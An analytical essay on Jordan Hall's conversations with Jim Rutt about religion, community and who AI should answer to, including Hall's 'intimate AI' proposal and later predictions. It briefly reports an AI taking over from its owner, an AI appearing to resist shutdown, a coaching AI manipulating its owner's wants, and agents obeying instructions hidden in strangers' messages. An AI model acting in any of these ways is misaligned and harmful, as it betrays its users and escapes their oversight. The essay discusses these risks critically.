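Hall had come to think that religion was what made shared values last. He had already explored the idea with Vervaeke in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 170*, from December 2022. Vervaeke argued that people can easily find information but do not know where to go to become wise. Religions used to help by giving people shared practices and a community to support and correct them. But he said many people can no longer accept the old religions, because dividing reality into an everyday world and a higher one, as those religions do, does not fit with science. He wanted a "religion that is not a religion", which would keep the practices and the community without the supernatural. Hall agreed that practice matters most, and said the great mistake was to confuse a religion's story with the life people live.

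By episode 223, fourteen months later, he had given up on designing a religion. He now described religion as shared activities that bind people together, an order of values, and rituals that help people live by those values. By this definition, even football fans take part in something like a liturgy. He thought building a lasting religion would take many generations, partly because people already have loyalties and habits they do not notice.

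His family then moved to Black Mountain, North Carolina, where new acquaintances invited his wife to a small church that had grown from 30 or 40 people to about 120. Hall was struck by how much healthier and livelier its teenagers looked than those he had seen elsewhere, and he decided that whatever produced this deserved his attention. He thought it would be wrong to take part while privately treating the church's God as a useful symbol, so he spent about six months reading theology and working through five objections. The doctrine of the Trinity convinced him, and he became a baptized Christian. He had come to believe that relationship is more basic than the things it relates, and that a God who is three persons in relationship must underlie any possible reality.

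Rutt, an agnostic who leans toward atheism, accepted that Hall was sincere but asked for evidence. He said that many things are logically possible but do not exist. Hall replied that the Trinity was logically necessary, but they postponed discussing the proof.

His evidence from the congregation is weaker than he made it sound. A church of 120 is below the size at which he says groups start to have trouble holding together, and families who are already doing well may be more likely to join. Even if the church caused what he saw, a community can be good for people without its beliefs being true. Rutt had made this point in episode 8, when he said early Christianity offered good community and bogus metaphysics.

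Hall's new faith also put him at odds with coherent pluralism. Rutt imagined two communities five miles apart, one that expelled anyone who had an abortion and one that made abortion compulsory. He said both could belong to Game B if they shared three or four core values, because he thinks each culture constructs its own idea of the good. Hall thinks that the good is universal and that people construct only their understanding of it.

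Rutt thought the church's stated aim of bringing government and society under its principles sounded like theocracy. Hall said it meant the exact opposite. He explained that each person has sole authority over their own soul, so he may share his beliefs but must never push anyone toward them. If the church holds to that, Hall's universal good protects individual choice better than Rutt's pluralism does in the abortion example.

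### Athena and the accords

Hall and Rutt argued most directly about whether a community needs a religion in *Transcript of EP 284*, a conversation mainly about AI. Hall said humanity has no soul. Rutt took "soul" in Aristotle's sense, as the organizing principle of a living thing, and replied that a society might well have one.

Hall answered by distinguishing society from community. Society links people through formal roles and procedures, while a community has a soul, which its members bring about through shared practices he calls "communion". In a small-town coffee shop, for example, the owner knows her customers by name and neighbors meet to talk, whereas at a Starbucks in Manhattan the server asks for a name only to write it on a cup. Hall calls any group that practices communion a church, so by his definition ancient Athens had one, devoted to Athena.

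Rutt objected that he exists and Athena does not. Hall replied that she was no more a fiction than "Jim Rutt". He said that the Athenians and their buildings were her body, and that the principles that organized them were real without being physical, just as Rutt is more than his cells and organs. Shared ideas change what people do, and nobody could explain the Parthenon without mentioning Athena. But Hall gave no reason to think that she could feel pain or change her mind, as Rutt could.

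Rutt then asked about a secular commune of fewer than 150 people that governs itself and follows no god. Hall said it was probably worshipping something without admitting it, such as money, reason, race or a guru. Otherwise, he said, it was falling apart and only inertia held it together. Rutt suggested that members could instead adopt a short list of "accords" by consensus. The first might be to increase human well-being while leaving enough of nature for it to flourish. Hall replied that this was also worship, and Rutt conceded that it might be a religion with a very short doctrine.

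Hall could say this because he uses "worship" broadly. In episode 223 he had explained that it means only ranking some values above others, an idea he took from the Christian artist Jonathan Pageau. In that sense nearly every group worships something, but that doesn't mean a group needs prayer, ritual or a god.

The claim is also impossible to refute as Hall stated it. If a secular group lasts, he can say it has a hidden object of worship or is coasting, and if it fails, he can say it worshipped the wrong thing or nothing. A critic might offer the kibbutzim as a counterexample, since most have been secular and the first dates from 1910, but Hall could answer that their members worshipped the nation or socialism.

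Part of what he said is testable, though. He thinks many such groups collapse because they never make their highest values explicit. If so, groups that state their purpose clearly at the start should outlast similar groups that do not. But that result would support Rutt's written accords as much as it would support a church.

They had a similar argument over the word "foundation". Rutt said that nobody has found metaphysical certainties to build a society on, so people should agree on four or five principles, try different ways of living, and tell one another what they learn. Hall replied that this was a foundation. Rutt answered that his principles were provisional and that evidence might lead people to change or abandon them. He relied on heuristics, rules of thumb that people can use without proof. Hall called this the "axiom of heuristics" and said it was the Athena of Rutt's religion,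 a description Rutt said he could accept.

A foundation can mean a starting assumption or a claim held to be certain. Hall showed that Rutt makes assumptions, as everyone does, but not that Rutt treats them as certain. The difference matters because members can vote to change an accord they see as a hypothesis, but may have to reinterpret it or leave if they see it as God's will.

Hall had a better objection, which does not depend on stretching the meaning of a word. He asked how Rutt's community would choose between different readings of its accords, and said that whatever method it used would be more fundamental than the accords. Both communities in Rutt's abortion example could claim to promote human well-being. Evidence cannot settle such a dispute until people agree on what counts as well-being, so a community also needs a way to decide that. Rutt had seen the original Game B group break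 up after it failed to discuss its own governance.

People may also be less willing to make sacrifices for a principle they regard as provisional. Hall's example of real commitment was the 47 ronin, Japanese samurai who lived in disgrace until they could avenge their lord, and then killed themselves. He said this took about 20 years, but it took less than two. The ronin used their commitment to carry out a revenge killing, though, and the followers of a guru can be just as devoted. A community that expects to revise its principles loses some of that devotion but is more likely to notice when it has gone wrong.

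Rutt limited his example to 150 people and said that going beyond that was a much harder question. Hall can point to Christianity, which has spread to billions, but large churches rely on clergy, written creeds and church law, the kind of formal roles and procedures that Hall blames for the failures of Game A.

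## Who AI should answer to: Hall's argument and Rutt's replies

In episode 26 of The Jim Rutt Show, in 2019, Hall and Rutt discussed AI mainly as a multipolar trap, a reckless race that neither Google's researchers nor rival countries felt able to leave. AI was only one of several dangers they discussed, alongside gene editing and attacks on power grids.

The question of who AI should answer to became the main subject in *Jordan Hall on AI, the Commons, and the Church*, which The Jim Rutt Show released on 13 February 2025 as episode 284. Hall had complained in a tweet that people argued only about whether governments or markets should manage AI. He proposed the commons instead, meaning things that people hold and look after together, such as shared farmland in medieval England. He thinks the commons is what remained as the church declined, so in practice he was proposing something like a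 church.

### Why AI differs from other dangers

Rutt asked what made AI worse than nuclear weapons, home gene editing or "forever chemicals", the long-lasting compounds found in products such as nonstick pans. He thought a nuclear war would probably end advanced civilization but not humanity. Hall said that he, Schmachtenberger and Landry had distinguished catastrophes from threats to human existence. Most of the dangers on Rutt's list counted only as catastrophes, but AI counted as both. AI can help people make better AI, whereas a chemical does not make industry better at producing chemicals.

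Rutt recognized this as the singularity argument of Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil, in which an AI slightly better than a human designs its successor, which designs a better one, and within months nobody understands the result. Hall said the loop starts much earlier, because people can use AI to improve AI. If AI lets programmers do 3,000 hours of work in 1,000, and they spend some of the time they save on improving AI, the next version might make them ten times as productive. Money speeds this up too. A programmer whose rival pays for a stronger version of ChatGPT has to pay for it as well or lose work, and their fees help fund the next one. Rutt added that AI was accelerating Game A as a whole, which is dangerous if Game A is heading for collapse.

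Spending on AI has grown since then. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. This fits Hall's account of how money feeds the loop, but it does not show how much AI is speeding up AI research.

### Mammon, Moloch and entropy

Hall gave the forces driving AI biblical names. In his account, a market that loses touch with any higher purpose serves Mammon, or wealth worshipped as a god. A state in the same condition serves Moloch, a god associated with child sacrifice, whose name Rutt noted has come to stand for the multipolar trap. Hall saw both at work in the argument that the United States had to invest $500 billion in AI or China would win. He did not object to markets as such, and called a market that serves a community's values "free enterprise". His division is too neat, since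 companies fall into the trap as easily as states do, and Hall himself gave Google as an example in 2019.

Hall expected that if only states and markets directed AI, the few people closest to the strongest systems, such as Elon Musk and Sam Altman, would gain power and everyone else would lose it. Even the winners would have to give up any values that slowed them down. Rutt called this "neofeudalism", in which lords would own the resources, knights could afford tools that made them 100 times as productive, yeomen would have tools that tripled their output, and everyone else would live on welfare.

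Hall thought it would be worse than feudalism. A medieval king owed duties to his people and to God. He might get away with plundering his peasants, but everyone knew he had broken an obligation. The new lords would keep the yeomen only while they were useful. Rutt agreed that feudalism had a moral framework, though rulers often violated it.

Rutt then raised a possibility he associated with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Whoever first obtained superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might subdue or kill all the other lords, and the AI might later take over from its owner. Rutt thought this would take longer than many people expected, suggesting 2035 or 2045 rather than 2027 or 2028. Hall found a single ruler plausible but said it made little difference. In his view, an oligarchy, an emperor and a ruling machine would all be unstable and end in "entropy".

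Hall used "entropy" to mean the decay of community. His example was the drift from the small-town coffee shop, where young people may meet and later marry and raise children in the town, to the Manhattan Starbucks, which keeps only what it needs to sell a drink. Eventually, he said, even the coffee is replaced by a sugary slurry designed to bring customers back. Rutt followed the idea but doubted that this was a standard use of the word.

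The example shows how a business can lose things it does not measure, but not that the loss must become total, let alone quickly, as Hall claimed. In physics the entropy of an isolated system does not decrease, but Hall has no such law for communities. People keep starting new communities, and some grow, as his own church had.

### The argument from the soul

Alignment, in AI research, means getting an AI to pursue the goals that people intend. Hall's argument about it runs as follows:

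1. People can align an AI only with something that has a soul.
2. Humanity has no soul.
3. So nobody can align an AI with humanity.
4. A person has a soul, and so does a true community, so people could in principle align an AI with either.

Hall allowed that one could first bring all of humanity into communion and then align AI with it. Rutt thought that might take a hundred years, with luck.

Rutt objected that a society might have a soul in Aristotle's sense, meaning the feedback loops that keep it stable, even if nobody has yet identified them. Hall replied by separating society from community, and Rutt immediately accepted this as a perfect fit with Game B. Rutt gave in too easily, because Hall had said that societies lack souls by definition but had not shown that the feedback loops would give an AI too little to work with.

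The first premise is also doubtful. It makes most sense if it means that an AI needs consistent values to follow, which a large group may not have. Suppose three voters rank three policies as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so an AI told to follow the majority has no best policy to choose. But three members of Hall's church could disagree in the same way. An AI also does not need a complete ranking to do some good for humanity. Nearly everyone wants to avoid dying in an engineered epidemic, so an AI that refuses to help make one serves them whether or not they share a soul.

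Joe Edelman, an old Game B colleague whose work on meaningful activities Hall had cited, is attempting part of what Hall calls impossible. In episode 325, *Joe Edelman on Full-Stack AI Alignment*, he and Rutt discussed a plan to align AI and institutions together. Edelman thinks markets and votes record people's preferences but miss what they really care about, and he wants richer descriptions of their values. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried one method with 500 Americans on divisive questions, including advice about abortion. Participants described the values they thought an AI should use and judged which were wiser, and 89% considered the result fair. This falls far short of aligning AI with humanity, but it suggests that strangers can agree on more than Hall's argument implies.

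Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised a more basic difficulty in episode 327 of Rutt's show, *Nate Soares on Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*. He said people worry about who gets to make a wish, when the real trouble is a genie that doesn't care what anyone asks. Before an AI's makers decide whose goals it should have, they need to know how to give it any chosen goal, even one as simple as making diamonds. Soares said they don't know how, because they grow modern AI by adjusting huge quantities of numbers and can't find the line of code behind a behavior. If he is right, aligning an AI with one person runs into the same problem as aligning it with everyone.

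Rutt answered that researchers were beginning to understand what happens inside these systems. He also suggested that when an AI seems to want to avoid being switched off, it may only be echoing human writing. He still took the danger seriously, and had signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Soares's worst case involves AI much more powerful than people, so it does not rule out a useful, imperfect assistant at home. But it does mean Hall's plan relies on progress in the technical work he leaves out.

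### An AI of one's own

Hall's alternative is "intimate AI", which would run on home hardware that worked only for its owner and would learn from that person's life and relationships. Hall expected general training data to become a commodity, because every company could get much the same material, while personal data would remain scarce. He thought access to personal data would make an intimate AI better even at ordinary jobs such as writing software, and that people would buy it for that reason. It would also screen calls and messages, as a spam filter does, to protect its owner from scams and manipulation.

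Its last job would be to act as a "wisdom coach". An AI can follow someone's values only if that person has a reasonably clear set of them, so it would help its owner work out their values and notice when they fail to live by them.

Rutt reminded Hall that in 2013 they had imagined "info agents" sitting on people's shoulders and talking to one another. He called protection from online rubbish a trillion-dollar opportunity and said he would be working on it if he were 45. But he was less interested in a separate AI for each person than in a network where his agent would work with the agents of people he trusted. He thought Edelman's value cards, which help people state what they care about, could already be built into such agents. Hall replied that an ethical network has to start with ethical individuals, who would then cooperate voluntarily.

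Hall's own remarks support Rutt here. A year earlier, he had said that most people cannot live by a value without a community whose habits make it easy. In episode 284 he described how, after he and his partner were baptized, a friend told them they were living in sin because they were not properly married. Hall agreed and decided that they should be celibate until the wedding. The friend could correct him because she shared the standard he had just adopted, whereas an AI trained on his life up to then might have found nothing wrong.

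The coaching also makes it hard to tell whether the AI is aligned. Suppose a man wants to gamble tonight but also wants to be someone who does not gamble. The AI has to decide which desire counts, and its advice may then change what he wants. In the extreme case, it could achieve perfect alignment by persuading him to want whatever it does. Rutt and Edelman discussed AI assistants as a possible means of manipulation. Owning the hardware would make it harder for a company to manipulate him through the AI, but the AI could still manipulate him by accident.

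Hall also tends to assume that a person with coherent values will be good. But a patient swindler may know exactly what he wants and live accordingly, and a loyal AI would make him more dangerous. Someone, normally the state, would still have to stop him.

### What happened to the predictions

Hall argued that small players could keep up because copying an AI discovery costs a thousandth as much as making it, or less, with almost no loss of ability. His friends were already running R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released for anyone to download, on a large computer of their own. AI prices have been falling quickly, though not always by a thousandfold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate by Epoch AI that the price of a given level of performance may be falling 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level. Other research it cites found that the cost of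 solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark but only about threefold on another.

These figures show how cheaply people can match an older model, but Hall's argument depends on home AI staying roughly level with the newest models. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that ran on a consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier. If models began to improve twice as fast, a one-year lag would leave as large a gap in ability as a two-year lag does now. A year-old model may be good enough to sort email, but its owner could still be at a disadvantage against people using the newest ones.

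Hall also said a usable product could be on the market within 12 months. A similar product, OpenClaw, came out nine months later, in November 2025. It is an agent program that people can run on their own computers, and S&P Global's *Claw and Agentic Optimization* (2026) reported that the rush to use agents had affected the supply of Mac Minis. But many users connect OpenClaw to a large company's model, so they control the program but not the AI behind it. OpenClaw also protects its users poorly. Caltech's *AI Agents* (2026) warned that such agents hold "huge security risks". One risk is that an agent with access to its owner's accounts may obey instructions hidden in a stranger's message.

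A crude version of Rutt's network also exists. Clark's *Into the mist* (2026) described parts of the internet filling up with AI agents that talk to one another. Rutt wanted agents to connect people who already trusted each other, which is much harder than getting agents to talk.

Hall's claim about personal data remains unproven, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, give a reason to expect the opposite. In their economic model, AI turns knowledge that only people on the spot used to have into data that others can use, which makes central control more efficient. Hall's locked hardware is meant to keep the data at home, but people would have to choose it over more convenient products. Curry (2026), in *Figure AI Founder Bets on 'Family' of AI Devices*, reported that OpenAI, Apple, Meta and Google were planning their own AI hardware.

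Hall counted on the engineers to change course. He said that AI will always have a "priestly class", a small group who concentrate on the most important questions, so the choice is between good priests and bad ones. He used Altman as a caricature of the bad kind. The good ones were those who had joined OpenAI to build something good and whose hopes, he said, the company had betrayed. He believed power lay in their ability, not in capital. Rutt imagined the best of them leaving the oligarchs and organizing as ethical communities.

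Anthropic's founders had already tried something like this. They left OpenAI partly over safety concerns, and their company became one of its main rivals. Anthropic's computing bill suggests that Hall underrated capital, since even very able engineers need someone to pay for the machines.

### Hall's later views

Hall said in episode 284 that he had been working on intimate AI with a team, but no product seems to have come of it. Soon after the July 2026 World Cup, he told No Way Out that he had been writing software with AI but had stopped because others were releasing things faster than he could build them. He had moved on to mathematics and physics. He was also spending about $1,000 a month on AI systems, which helped fund the loop he had warned about.

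By then he had proposed something closer to Rutt's network. In his 2026 essay *The Great Transition*, he urged churches to adopt a shared, open-source AI system for small businesses. AI agents would handle jobs such as accounting and marketing, and an improvement one member made could spread to all. In his example, a 25-year-old church member has run a window-washing business for 18 months and wants $10,000 to expand. An investor's AI finds him through his business records, and people at church can vouch for him.

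Hall chose churches because he thought a commercial platform would end up exploiting its users. Horkan, in *The Great Transition… or the Great Integration?*, doubted that such networks would stay decentralized. The early web was open to everyone, but Google came to dominate search and Amazon came to dominate shopping, and Horkan expected whoever runs the systems that record trust to gain similar power. A contributor to the forum discussion *Jordan Hall & The Great Transition* objected that Hall's plan leaves out people who are not entrepreneurial, highly skilled or part of the right religious community. They would have no say over an AI that answers to a church, even if it changed the economy they live in.

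In March 2026, Hall gave Deep Talks an "emergency" interview, *The AI Apocalypse is Here*, but that summer he told No Way Out he was "meaningfully optimistic". He had concluded that one way of observing, judging, deciding and acting is the best in every situation. He said competition will push AI toward it, as a funnel guides a ball to the bottom, and that the result "looks pretty good for us humans".

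He explained why the better strategy usually wins, but not why the winner would be good for people. In one of his examples, an F-18 against a Spitfire, the F-18 would win whatever its pilot valued. In February 2025 he had argued that competition strips away every value except intelligence and power, and he did not explain why it would now protect the other values. He still said the biggest risk was the compounding advantage of whoever has the most AI, which he compared to the British arriving among the Polynesians.

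Hall still expected personal agents, and imagined one called Samuel that would know him well and find him a project each morning. Other people would decide whether to work with him by having AI examine a record of everything he had done and everyone he had dealt with. The intimate AI of 2025 was supposed to protect its owner's private life, but in this version he could hardly find work without revealing much of it to strangers.
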